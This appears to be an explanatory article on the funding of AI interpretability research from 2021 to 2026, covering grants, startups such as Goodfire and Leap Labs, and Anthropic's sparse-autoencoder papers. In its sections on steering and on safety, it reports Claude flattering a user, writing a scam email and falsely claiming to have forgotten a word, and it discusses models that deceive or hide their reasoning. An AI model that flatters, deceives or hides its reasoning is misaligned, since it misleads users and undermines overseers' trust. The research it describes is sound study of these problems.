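# Money for AI interpretability after Anthropic's dictionary-learning results: startups, nonprofit laboratories and grants, 2021 to 2026

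## Interpretability research and who paid for it before the 2023 results

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a trained neural network's behaviour from what happens inside it. A training procedure adjusts the network's parameters, which are millions or billions of numbers, until the network does its task well. Because engineers do not write the network's rules by hand, nobody knows after training what rule a given parameter helps to carry out. Interpretability researchers try to work out the rules from the finished parameters. Those who look for the steps of the computation call their work mechanistic interpretability.

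As far as public records show, outside money for interpretability research came mainly from a handful of philanthropic funders before October 2023. That month Anthropic, the company behind the Claude language models, published the first of two widely reported sets of results on human-readable concepts inside language models. Venture capital firms, donors and governments then provided much larger sums. It is hard to tell from the sums alone whether these funders were paying for the findings or for Anthropic's name. The earlier funding helps answer that question because it came before the findings.

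### Neurons, features and superposition

A network passes its input through a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called the activation, that changes with the input. In many layers, the network's design makes each number a separate unit, which researchers call a neuron. Reading these numbers is easy. David Bau, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Mounk in *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks* that neuroscientists can need five years to look at a handful of neurons, whereas a computer scientist can look at billions of neural signals in a few minutes. It is hard to work out what information the numbers carry and which of it the network uses for its answer.

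A feature is a direction in a network's activations that appears to stand for one recognisable concept. The standard example uses word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for single words in a model. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives roughly the list for "queen", so gender seems to correspond to a direction. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) describe activations as a sum in which each feature that is present adds its own direction, multiplied by its strength. If every direction lined up with a single neuron, researchers could interpret a network by labelling its neurons one at a time. Many neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, do respond to something simple, such as a curve, but the same team wrote that such neurons seem to be rare in large language models.

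More often a neuron responds to several unrelated things, and researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by letting them overlap. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives a simplified example in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread", so neuron 1 alone is not enough to tell a cat from a chair.

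Elhage and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, set out to show that networks can store more features than they have dimensions. They trained very small networks to compress a long list of invented features, x, into a shorter list, h = Wx, and then to recover the original as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and b is an adjustable offset. The training penalised squared errors, more heavily for features the researchers had marked as important. In one experiment the network had 20 features and about five dimensions. When the features were present all the time, it kept the most important ones, one per dimension, and dropped the rest. When each feature was usually absent, it began to store extra ones, at first in pairs that pointed in exactly opposite directions.

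A network can store two features in one number by giving them opposite signs. Suppose feature A adds its strength to the number and feature B subtracts its strength from it. If only A is present, at 0.8, the number is 0.8. The network recovers A as 0.8 and B as ReLU(−0.8), which is correctly zero. Without the ReLU step, it would recover B as −0.8. If both are present, A at 0.8 and B at 0.5, the number is 0.3 and both recovered values are wrong. But if each feature appears independently in one input out of a hundred, both appear together in only one out of ten thousand, so these errors are rare.

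These were toy networks on synthetic data, and Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear what would carry over to real ones. In May 2023, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* provided some evidence from real networks. Researchers searched for over 100 features in seven language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and concluded that many neurons in the early layers are in superposition.

Researchers still disagree about how far superposition rules out interpreting single neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that ordinary neurons in one part of a language model describe its computation as sparsely as the features that sparse autoencoders extract. Sparse autoencoders, the tool behind Anthropic's 2023 results, are small extra networks that researchers train to separate overlapping features. In October 2026, Hindustan Times'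 *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reported an estimate by Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability startup Goodfire, that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model, have just one main meaning. In 2023, while at OpenAI, he had interpreted 1.7% of that model's neurons. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that such interpretations can ever guarantee a complete picture. Funders from 2021 to 2023 assumed that single neurons would not be enough.

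### How a venture round and a grant work

In a venture round, a young company sells new shares to investment funds and spends the cash on staff and computing. The share price implies a valuation for the whole company. Goodfire announced that it had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, so its new investors bought about 12% of it if the valuation includes the new cash, as it usually does. Companies tend to call the first such sale a seed round and later ones Series A, Series B and so on. Investors hope to sell their shares for many times what they paid, either when a bigger company buys the startup or when it lists on a stock exchange. Most startups never get that far, so a fund depends on a few very large successes and can rationally back unproven science if the possible payoff is big enough. If a later investor pays a higher price, the earlier investors' shares gain value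 on paper, whether or not the company has many customers. A well-known founder or backer can help attract that later investor.

A philanthropic grant buys no shares, and the recipient does not pay it back. The funder invites or receives applications, judges them, and pays for a stated piece of work over a stated period. In its 2021 call for AI alignment projects, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation in San Francisco, let anyone apply for up to $1 million over up to two years. It typically "recommends" a grant, which can then appear in a foundation's records, as in Good Ventures' *Apollo Research — Startup Funding*. The funder's aim here is to lower the chance that advanced AI does serious harm. Grantmakers have no share price to measure their success by, so they depend on their own judgement, both before and after making a grant. Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2023* (2023), a report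 from a fund in the effective altruism movement, includes one grantmaker's retrospective on an earlier grant to the prediction-market company Manifold. In an addendum of June 2023, the grantmaker admitted to having grown more confused about the grant's value. The movement had since lost a substantial fraction of its funding, so $200,000 was arguably much more costly than a year earlier.

### The 2021 request for proposals

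Interpretability was one of four research directions in Open Philanthropy's October 2021 call for proposals. Bergal and Beckstead, who ran the call, state in *Interpretability* that Chris Olah wrote that part. They posted it under their own names so that he would not be committed to answering comments. Olah is a co-founder of Anthropic and leads its interpretability team. So two years before Anthropic's dictionary-learning results, the scientist most closely associated with them had drafted the terms on which the field's main outside donor would fund other people's interpretability research.

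Olah compared neural networks with ordinary software. Programmers find unexpected faults by reading code as well as by testing it, but neural networks have no comparable code to read. A model might also behave well during testing because it had detected the test. If researchers could translate parameters back into algorithms that people can follow, auditors might catch problems nobody had thought to test for. As a small demonstration, he pointed to CLIP, an OpenAI model that links images with text, in which researchers had found neurons related to religion, pregnancy and mental health, among other things. One "LGBT" neuron raised the probability of the phrase "I feel accepted".

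Olah wrote that no one fully understood any non-trivial neural network. The closest case was InceptionV1, with about 30% of its neurons reverse engineered, and the largest circuit anyone had worked out had some 50,000 parameters, many orders of magnitude fewer than a modern language model. He therefore asked for methods that could in principle scale, worked on standard networks, and could reveal algorithms nobody expected. He preferred a rigorous account of something narrow to a loose account of a whole model. One research direction he named was polysemanticity, in which a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. An auditor who finds a "female" neuron that excites a "nurse" neuron and inhibits a "doctor" neuron has probably found a bias, but one who finds a "wheel/female/tree" neuron that excites a "car/nurse/waterfall" neuron has learned little. Olah asked whether researchers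 could "unfold" such networks into versions without the overlap, which is close to what dictionary learning later attempted. He also thought a full account of one real network "might make society much more willing to invest in this kind of reverse engineering".

The reception was friendly, at least among people who already worked on AI safety. In *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP*, from November 2021, the writer reported being much more optimistic about mechanistic interpretability than four years earlier. The writer argued that even if models under heavy training pressure learned to hide their reasoning, the tools would still give a key warning before that happened.

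Open Philanthropy made the awards in April 2022. In Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*, the total for all directions together was $14,459,002. After an update in March 2024, Open Philanthropy gave it as $15,700,072. Across the two versions seven people appear as interpretability recipients:

- David Bau (Northeastern)
- Eugene Belilovsky (Concordia)
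- Ruth Fong (Princeton)
- Surya Ganguli (Stanford)
- Roger Grosse (Toronto)
- Monte MacDiarmid and Kevin Wang, with no institution given

Neither version breaks down the funding by research direction. If Open Philanthropy kept to its ceiling of $1 million per proposal, interpretability got at most $7 million, and probably a good deal less. Donors' money and Anthropic's work were already closely connected. Grosse, who is on the list, was a co-author of *Toy Models of Superposition* five months after the awards.

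Smaller grants followed. In November 2022, Open Philanthropy gave Northeastern a further $562,128 over two years for Bau's work on language models, and in September 2023 it gave another $116,072, according to its *Northeastern University — Mechanistic Interpretability Research*. Two more of its grants are undated but come from about this time: $70,000 to Neel Nanda, then an independent researcher, and $100,000 to the nonprofit laboratory FAR AI to try to design a more interpretable alternative to the transformer, the architecture of today's leading language models.

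### Leap Labs and Apollo Research

Leap Labs was the first of these recipients set up to make a profit. Its founder, Jessica Rumbelow, had a doctorate in interpretability. In January 2023 she and Matthew Watkins found words and word fragments, soon called "glitch tokens", that made OpenAI's models behave very strangely, and Vice News covered the discovery. In its launch announcement, Leap Labs promised a "universal interpretability engine" that would take any model, ideally with its training data, and explain in human terms what the model "knows". The company planned to grow quickly and eventually put a safety-focused interpretability system into the development process of every leading AI lab. It described using AI for scientific discovery as "an important side quest".

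The Long-Term Future Fund gave Rumbelow $195,000 in April 2023. Its grantmakers, who also run the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, published their reasons in that fund's *Jessica Rumbelow*. They cited her publications and doctorate, the plan for an automated system with commercial uses that could pay for longer-term research, and the glitch-token findings, which had "received much attention from the AI research community". Open Philanthropy added an undated grant of $230,000, made primarily on the recommendation of an outside technical adviser, according to its *Leap Labs Interpretability Research*. Neither funder cited a working version of the system, and the company was so new that there probably wasn't one.

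Leap's side project, using interpretability for scientific discovery, became its business. *Jessica Rumbelow*, a profile by MATS, the training programme for AI safety researchers where she had done the glitch-token work, describes Leap as a venture-funded company that develops interpretability for "knowledge discovery". *Benchmarking the Discovery Engine* (Foxabbott, Tagade and colleagues, 2025) presents a Leap product, an automated system that trains a model on a scientific dataset and then uses interpretability methods to extract the patterns the model has found. All of the named authors work at Leap, so the company was testing its own product. On *Jugal Patel*, a startup-contest page by The AI Conference, Leap claimed two novel discoveries, 11 collaborations and negotiations over a first industry pilot. *Leap Labs*, a listing on the venture firm Speedinvest's job board, gives its size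 as ten employees at most. The company survived and still uses interpretability, but it sells to scientists, so a donor who gave in 2023 to get safety tools into the big AI labs has not got that result so far.

Apollo Research (2023) announced itself on 29 May as a London organisation that would look for deceptive AI models, which appear to share their makers' aims but do not. Half of its agenda was behavioural tests and half was interpretability, including work on "a solution to the potential problem of superposition". The founders judged that interpretability was not yet good enough to use on the strongest models, so they kept the two halves apart and hoped to join them later. They estimated their first-year funding gap at $1.4 million. In June, Open Philanthropy gave them $1,535,480 for startup costs (Open Philanthropy, *Apollo Research — Startup Funding*).

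Apollo began under an existing charity, Rethink Priorities. On the Manifund fundraising page *Hire 3 additional AI safety research engineers / scientists*, it said it planned to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a social purpose in its charter, and was considering taking money from "highly aligned investors" if testing models proved profitable. Its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, had come through the same MATS programme as Rumbelow. The community was small enough that grantmakers could often judge people directly or ask someone who knew them.

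Outside the 2021 call, the grants with known dates are the two later ones to Northeastern, Leap's first and Apollo's. They add up to about $2.4 million, and part of Apollo's paid for other work. Adding a generous estimate of $7 million for the call brings the total to about $9.4 million, a small fraction of Goodfire's $150 million round. This total excludes what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google spent on their own interpretability staff, which may well have exceeded the grants.

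### Evidence-led and reputation-led bets

From here on, an "evidence-led bet" means funding that would change if the published results were different. A "reputation-led bet" means funding based on who produced or endorsed the work, which would stay the same even if the results were different. Most decisions mix the two. Open Philanthropy's grant to Leap looks reputation-led from the funder's own account, but the adviser may have read Rumbelow's papers closely. The 2021 call looks evidence-led because it has explicit criteria and a frank account of what researchers had and had not shown, but its author was already the best-known person in the field.

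Anthropic's dictionary-learning results cannot have caused funding given before October 2023, so that earlier funding shows who was willing to pay for interpretability without them, and roughly how much. After that date, the same papers provided evidence and added to the laboratory's prestige, so either could explain a rise in funding. For example, Open Philanthropy gave $562,128 over two years for Bau's research in 2022. A later two-year grant for the same research, described in Open Philanthropy's *Northeastern University Large Language Model Interpretability Research 2024*, was $1,095,017. The near doubling may be due to Anthropic's results, Bau's own work in the meantime, or simply a bigger budget. Bad results would distinguish the two motives better than good ones, because a funder following the evidence would cut the money or move it to another method, while one following reputation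 would keep paying the same people.

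## What Anthropic's dictionary-learning papers showed and did not show, 2023 to 2024

Whether later funders followed the evidence depends on what evidence existed when they paid. By mid-2024 the best-known evidence was two Anthropic papers, published in October 2023 and May 2024. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a small group of independent researchers published similar work at about the same time. All of them used sparse autoencoders for dictionary learning, which breaks an activation into a few active features from a long learned list.

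### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers run a large amount of text through a trained language model and save the activations from one point inside it. They then train a second, much simpler network on those activations. Its first half, the encoder, turns each activation into a longer list of numbers, one for every feature in the dictionary. Its second half, the decoder, is trained to rebuild the original activation from that list alone. Researchers don't specify in advance which concepts the features should represent. Training rewards only accurate rebuilding and the use of few features at a time.

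Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, give a simple version of the formula:

c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀc

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

Here x is the activation, and each row of the table M is the direction of one feature. Multiplying M by x measures how far x points along each direction, and b and ReLU work as they did in the toy networks. The list c holds one strength per feature. The decoder multiplies each direction by its strength and adds the results to get x̂, the rebuilt activation. The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between x and x̂. The second term is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the strengths multiplied by α, which the researchers choose. A higher α gives fewer active features and a less accurate x̂.

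Suppose an activation has only two numbers and the dictionary has three features, with directions A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (−0.6, −0.8), and with b = 0 and α = 1. For the activation (−3, −4), the encoder computes −3 for A, −4 for B and 5 for C, and ReLU sets the negative values to zero. The decoder multiplies C by 5, which gives (−3, −4) exactly. The reconstruction error is 0, and the penalty and the loss are both 5. The same activation also equals 0.6A + 0.8B + 6C, but those strengths add up to 7.4, so the penalty pushes training towards the explanation with one feature.

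The penalty also introduces an error. If the autoencoder sets C to 4.5 instead of 5, it rebuilds (−2.7, −3.6). The reconstruction error is 0.25 and the penalty is 4.5, for a loss of 4.75, which is lower than the loss of 5 when C is set correctly. Training therefore pushes the autoencoder to underestimate every active feature, a known fault called shrinkage. The autoencoder also makes errors when features occur together. If C is present at 5 and A at 1, the activation is (−2, −4). The encoder computes −2 for A, which becomes zero, and 4.4 for C, so it misses A and underestimates C. The method works best when few features are active at once, which is also when superposition benefits the network.

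In a real autoencoder, training adjusts M and b over millions or billions of activations. The loss does not measure whether a feature makes sense to a person. Researchers have to check that afterwards, usually by collecting the text on which a feature was most active, naming the feature and testing whether the name fits.

### The one-layer model of 2023

Anthropic's team had first hoped to train models whose neurons had one meaning each, but gave this up after finding that ordinary training can favour neurons with several meanings. In their example, a model has one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common situations, A, B, C and D, are each followed by a different word. If the neuron comes on only for A, the model predicts the word after A correctly and otherwise has to guess among three words, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.8. If it comes on for both A and B,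 the model always has to guess between two words, and the average loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.7.

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a finished model with a single layer of 512 neurons, which they called in some sense the simplest language model that they profoundly did not understand. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion of its activations to produce dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features. Most of their analysis concerns one dictionary of 4,096 features. Of these, 168 were dead, meaning that they never activated in 100 million examples, and 292 activated less than once in a million. The team excluded both groups from the later tests.

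One feature responded to Arabic script, which accounts for 0.13% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data but 81% of those on which the feature was active. That share was 25% where the feature was barely active and 98% where it was strongly active. No single neuron did the same, and the closest one responded to a mixture of non-English languages. When the researchers held such features at a high value while the model wrote, the text matched the feature's label. They said they had picked these examples because they were easy to check.

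Anthropic's team used scoring to judge how interpretable the typical feature was. Adam Jermyn, one of the authors, rated 162 features and neurons without knowing which was which. He looked at weak activations as well as strong ones, because a neuron with many meanings can seem to have only one if you read just its strongest examples. The team considered a score above 8 quite interpretable. The median feature scored 12 and the median neuron scored 0, meaning Jermyn could not even guess what it represented. In a larger test, Claude wrote an explanation of each feature or neuron, then used it to predict which tokens that feature or neuron would make more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. Jermyn worked for Anthropic and Claude is its model, but the gap between features and neurons is large.

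It is less clear how much of the layer the dictionary captured. The team measured how much worse the model predicted text with the layer switched off, then found that replacing the layer's activations with the autoencoder's copies recovered 79% of the lost performance. The largest dictionary recovered 94.5%. The team advised taking these numbers with "a significant grain of salt", partly because each further gain probably requires many more features than the last.

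The team also tested whether the features came from the model or only from the text. They scrambled the model's parameters and trained an autoencoder on the result. This produced many features for single tokens and little else that made sense. They then trained a second model from a different random start and found a close match for the typical feature, with a median correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. These checks are good evidence that dictionary learning picks up something the model learned.

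It is less certain that the learned features are the model's basic units, because the features found change with the size of the dictionary. With 512 features, the autoencoder had one for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. With 4,096 it had three. One fired mostly on letters, one on digits and one, to the researchers' surprise, on base64 strings that contained encoded text. Larger dictionaries split the concept further. Bricken and colleagues called this feature splitting. They suspected that smaller dictionaries summarize a larger set of features, but in some versions of the theory there may be no correct number of features to find.

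Before publication, Neel Nanda, who was not at Anthropic at the time, tested the method on another one-layer model and wrote that the core results "seem to replicate". But more than half of his features almost never fired and pointed in nearly the same direction, and he could not work out what that direction meant.

The team calculated that a dictionary 100 times wider than a layer of 10,000 neurons would have about 20 billion parameters, and said that training it could cost more than training the original model. They also wrote that much of the field's agenda would now depend on solving "a difficult engineering and scaling problem", the kind of problem the big AI laboratories were good at. Most of the open questions in Olah's 2021 call for proposals needed new ideas. By late 2023, funders could pay for more engineers and computing, which might plausibly improve an existing method.

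### The same result from outside Anthropic

Cunningham and colleagues released their paper in September 2023, a few weeks before Anthropic's. Lee Sharkey, a co-author who later worked at Goodfire, had already published an interim report on the method with others. Bricken and colleagues credited Sharkey's group with focusing on sparse autoencoders while Anthropic was still exploring them as one of several options.

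Cunningham's group listed affiliations with EleutherAI, MATS, the Bristol AI Safety Centre and Apollo Research. They worked mainly on Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small open models with several layers. To score a feature, they had a language model describe it from examples and use the description to predict its activity on new text, then measured how well the predictions matched. Their features scored higher on average than neurons, random directions and two standard statistical methods for splitting data into components. Individual scores were modest, with the first five features in one dictionary scoring between −0.11 and 0.57, where 1 would be a perfect match. The advantage also shrank in later layers and almost disappeared in the last one. The group thought the cause might be the autoencoders or the scoring method, which does not measure a feature's effect on the output.

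They also ran a causal test. A model completing "Alice gave a snack to" must predict which name comes next. The researchers changed one name in the sentence, recorded the features, and copied some into a run on the original sentence. They needed to copy fewer features than statistical components to shift the model's prediction by the same amount.

In the autumn of 2023, the evidence for dictionary learning did not come from Anthropic alone. Donors had helped pay for some of the independent work, since Open Philanthropy had given Apollo, Sharkey's employer, its startup grant that June. The paper passed peer review and appeared at a leading machine-learning conference as Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024). By then some outside researchers were moving to Anthropic. Hoagy Cunningham and Monte MacDiarmid are both listed as authors on Anthropic's May 2024 paper, and MacDiarmid is also on Open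 Philanthropy's list of interpretability grantees.

### Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model at the time. They took activations halfway through the network from the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Their formula is nearly the same as Cunningham's, except that it multiplies each feature's strength in the penalty by the length of that feature's direction. Otherwise, the autoencoder could lower the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions long.

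"Scaling Monosemanticity" (2024) described three dictionaries, of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. For a typical token, fewer than 300 features were active, and the activations rebuilt from them explained at least 65% of the variance in the originals. The features therefore missed up to about a third of the variance. Features that did not fire once in 10 million tokens were counted as dead. They made up 2% of the smallest dictionary, 35% of the middle one and 65% of the largest, which left the largest with only about 12 million working features.

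In tests that also appear in a later edition of the paper, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), the team first tested whether a concept is present when its feature is active. Claude 3 Opus, a larger Anthropic model, rated about 1,000 pieces of text for each of four chosen features, on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (clearly about the concept). For a feature that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, the strongest activations were essentially all references to the bridge, in several languages and in pictures, although the autoencoder had trained on text alone. Weaker activations included other bridges and tourist attractions. To avoid judging only on good examples, the team also compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons, and Claude could explain the features significantly better. For 82% of a random sample of features, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with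 the feature.

They did not manage to measure how reliably a feature activates when its concept is present. Anyone who wants to use a feature as an alarm needs that number most, because a feature that activates only when its concept is present can still miss most cases.

### Turning features up and down

To test whether features affect behaviour, the researchers fixed them at artificial values while the model ran, which is called steering. When they set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its natural maximum, the model claimed to be the bridge. Raising a feature for code errors made Claude report an error in a correct program, and lowering it made Claude predict the output that a faulty program would have given without the fault. When a user claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses", Claude normally pointed out that the saying was old, but with a feature for sycophantic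 praise turned up, it called the user an unmatched genius. Setting a feature for scam emails to ten times its natural maximum made Claude write one despite its training.

These experiments are the strongest part of the paper. The researchers had named the features from the text that activated them, and the autoencoder had never seen the model's output, so checking whether a feature's effect matched its name was a real test. However, pushing a feature to several times its natural maximum shows only that it can influence the output, not how much it matters in ordinary use.

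In a second kind of experiment, closer to ordinary use, the researchers asked Sonnet to complete a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. They then switched off each active feature in turn to see which ones the answer, Sacramento, depended on. The five with the largest effects represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers, his team. These look like the intermediate steps of the reasoning. The Lakers feature was only the 70th most active, so looking only at the strongest features would have missed it. The researchers called the example somewhat cherry-picked. On some other prompts, the method found features for the wording of the input or output but no interesting steps in between.

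The researchers also tried to correct a false statement by Claude. They asked it to forget a word, which it cannot do, and it claimed that it had. Just before the answer, a feature for internal conflict was active. When the researchers set that feature to twice its maximum, Claude gave the word and explained that it could not forget it. Raising a feature for openness and honesty also worked. The experiment used a single prompt, and the researchers knew in advance that the answer would be untrue.

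### Concepts without a feature

Templeton and colleagues checked how complete the dictionary was by looking for features that matched known concepts. They gave the model a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", took the five most active features, had Claude explain them, and had a person judge whether any explanation specifically named the concept. Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but even the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them.

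The dictionaries tended to miss rare concepts. Chemical elements mentioned often in the training data almost always had a feature, while rarely mentioned ones did not. Across elements, cities, animals and foods, a dictionary had an even chance of containing a concept when the concept's frequency was a little below one divided by the number of working features. By that rule, a dictionary would need about a billion working features to have an even chance of containing a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. Information about a concept can still be present without a dedicated feature. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City. But a safety auditor may well be looking for something rare, such as one dangerous technique, and would then have to recognise it from a combination of features.

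### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In June 2024, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues on OpenAI's interpretability team published *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. They trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4, using 40 billion tokens. They replaced the sparsity penalty by setting all but the k largest strengths for each token to zero. In the worked example above, keeping one feature would leave C at 5, with no shrinkage. Only 7% of their features were dead, whereas up to 90% could be dead in their tests without countermeasures.

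For an outsider, the most useful contribution from Gao and colleagues is a harder test of completeness. When they replaced GPT-4's activations at one point with the autoencoder's copies, the model predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing. The same autoencoder scored 98.2% on the kind of measure behind Anthropic's 79%, which compares using the copies with using no activations at all. The 98.2% is misleading on its own. Gao and colleagues explained that removing the residual stream damages the model so much that even poor copies score well by comparison. Bricken and colleagues had removed only one layer's contribution, which does less damage, so their number is not inflated to the same degree.

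Gao and colleagues also warned about an illusion of interpretability. In one case from earlier work, a feature fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "stop" got a high automatic score, although it covers every other use of the word. They expected such mistakes to get worse as dictionaries grow and features become more specific. OpenAI released its code, a set of autoencoders for the small GPT-2 model and a tool for browsing GPT-4's features.

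At the end of July 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free collection of more than 400 sparse autoencoders for its open Gemma 2 models. It covered every layer of the versions with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. Outsiders could not repeat Anthropic's experiments on Claude 3 Sonnet because that model is proprietary, but Gemma Scope let them run similar ones on a modern model without paying to train their own autoencoders.

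### Golden Gate Claude and the press

Within days of the May paper, Anthropic also let the public try steering by putting Golden Gate Claude online for about a day. This version of Claude 3 Sonnet had its Golden Gate Bridge feature turned up, and it mentioned the bridge in conversations about almost anything. Wired, Time and The New York Times covered the paper, and Wired's headline credited Anthropic with finding a way to look inside the black box.

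The demonstration showed the steering result accurately, but it suggested more precision than the paper claimed. An outside researcher's post, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, welcomed the work and praised the demonstration, but objected to naming features after their strongest examples. According to the post, most of the time that the "Golden Gate Bridge feature" is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge, so the name gives "a false sense of security". Templeton and colleagues had also reported that the feature becomes less specific at lower activations. They argued that very weak activations probably mean little and that strong ones influence the model most. This answer is reasonable for steering, but it is less helpful for using the feature as a detector, because the number of false alarms then depends on the chosen threshold.

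Readers also credited Anthropic with finding more understandable features than its tests supported. Simon Willison, in a blog post also titled *Scaling Monosemanticity*, wrote that Anthropic had extracted "millions of understandable features" from Claude. The largest dictionary had about 12 million working features, but the systematic comparison with neurons used samples of 100. A large share of the rest are probably interpretable too, though nobody had looked at them one by one.

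Templeton and colleagues found features for biological weapons, deception and AI systems biding their time, but warned readers not to conclude that Anthropic had caught Claude scheming or could now detect it. They pointed out that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. A model trained on many stories about treacherous robots will have a feature for them, and may use it when telling a user that it is harmless.

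### What an investor could conclude in mid-2024

An investor who read the papers could fairly have concluded that:

- Sparse autoencoders find directions inside language models that people can name, and the names hold up better than names for neurons. Several teams had found this, on models ranging from Pythia-70M to GPT-4.
- Turning such a direction up or down changes what the model writes, often in the way its name predicts.

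Nobody had yet established the following:

- Whether dictionaries beat simpler methods. Templeton and colleagues did compare their features with linear probes, simple detectors for one chosen property, but they built the probes from the same handful of examples that they had used to find the features. The probes did worse. The team wrote that it "remains to be seen" whether this advantage matters in practice, and serious comparisons came only in 2025.
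- Whether a dictionary can ever be complete. The team thought it quite likely that they were short by orders of magnitude, even in the one layer they studied. Finding all the features in all layers with their current methods would take much more computing than training Claude had.
- Whether features make AI systems safer. In their own words, the work "does not show that any features are *actually* useful for safety".
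- Whether anyone would pay. None of these papers tested the method on a customer's problem. A startup selling it would need access to a model's activations, which outsiders can get for open models but not for Claude or GPT-4 unless the owner agrees.

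## Goodfire's seed round and the Anthology Fund, 2024

On 15 August 2024, about three months after Anthropic published *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the San Francisco startup Goodfire announced that it had raised $7 million to turn interpretability into a product for software developers. Investors funded it before it was clear whether anyone would pay for dictionary learning. Even on the most generous estimate, interpretability received no more than $7 million in total from Open Philanthropy's 2021 call.

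### The founders

Two of Goodfire's three founders, Eric Ho and Dan Balsam, came from the recruiting company RippleMatch. Ho started it in 2016 and ran it for about seven years, and Balsam was its founding engineer and later its head of AI. According to Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture firm, both left in 2023 because they had come to think that reducing AI risks was the most important thing they could work on. Balsam had built AI into RippleMatch's products and found it hard to engineer with models whose workings he could not see. In December 2023, Ho argued on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, that companies could grow much faster than nonprofits and raise money from different sources. He also thought that startups working on short-term safety problems would later be well placed to work on long-term ones.

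Tom McGrath, the third founder, had co-founded the interpretability team at Google DeepMind. He left Google in March 2024 and joined South Park Commons, a community for technologists deciding what to do next, where he set out to make interpretability useful by starting a company. He had written a document with views close to Ho's and Balsam's, and the three founded Goodfire in June 2024.

Ho's forum post came two months after Anthropic's paper on the one-layer model, and McGrath left Google two months before the paper on Claude 3 Sonnet. The Sonnet results therefore probably didn't give the founders the idea, although they must have made it easier to pitch to investors.

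Goodfire is a public benefit corporation, the form Apollo Research had planned to take, so its directors have to weigh its stated purpose against shareholders' returns. Myra Deng, an early employee who wrote the funding announcement, described that purpose as advancing humanity's understanding of advanced AI systems and wrote that the company aimed to "mitigate catastrophic risks". This legal form lets a company with a safety mission take venture capital, which fits the argument Ho had made on LessWrong.

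### The seed round

Lightspeed Venture Partners led the round. *Goodfire raises $7M seed* (Deng, 2024) lists six other firms: Menlo Ventures, South Park Commons, Work-Bench, Juniper Ventures, Mythos Ventures and Bluebirds Capital. Several individuals also invested. Goodfire planned to use the money to hire engineers and researchers and improve its technology. VentureBeat's *Goodfire raises $7M for its brain surgery-like AI observability platform* adds that the company wanted to support the largest models with public parameters.

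Ho described the planned product to VentureBeat in three steps. Goodfire would first work out which parts of a model correspond to which concepts and tasks. It would then give developers an interface showing which parts were causing a problem. Developers would then strengthen or remove a feature to correct the model's behaviour. Ho compared this to brain surgery. Changing features this way is close to what Anthropic did in its steering experiments on Claude 3 Sonnet, except that Goodfire's customers would make the changes themselves, on a model they were using.

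### The Anthology Fund

On 17 July, four weeks before Goodfire's round, Menlo Ventures (2024) and Anthropic announced the Anthology Fund, a $100 million fund for young AI companies. Anthropic described it as "financed by Menlo", and The Information reported that the capital came from a $1.35 billion Menlo fund, but Menlo told TechCrunch (2024) that it was still discussing the exact source with its investors. Anthropic gives each startup $25,000 of credit for using its models, plus advice. It puts in no cash and gets no shares in the startups, according to NBC Miami.

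According to Menlo Ventures' *Powering AI Innovation*, the fund's investment team consists of Menlo partners, who choose the companies and "work closely" with Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, its chief product officer, Mike Krieger, and other staff. Menlo did not specify whether Anthropic could veto an applicant. Founders apply online and should hear back within two weeks. Those who do well meet the team, and Menlo then examines the company before making a final decision. Investments start at $100,000, and founders get access to Anthropic's staff, quarterly technical sessions, demo days twice a year and shared office space. A startup does not have to build on Claude. One of the fund's five focus areas is trust and safety tools, where an interpretability company would most naturally fit.

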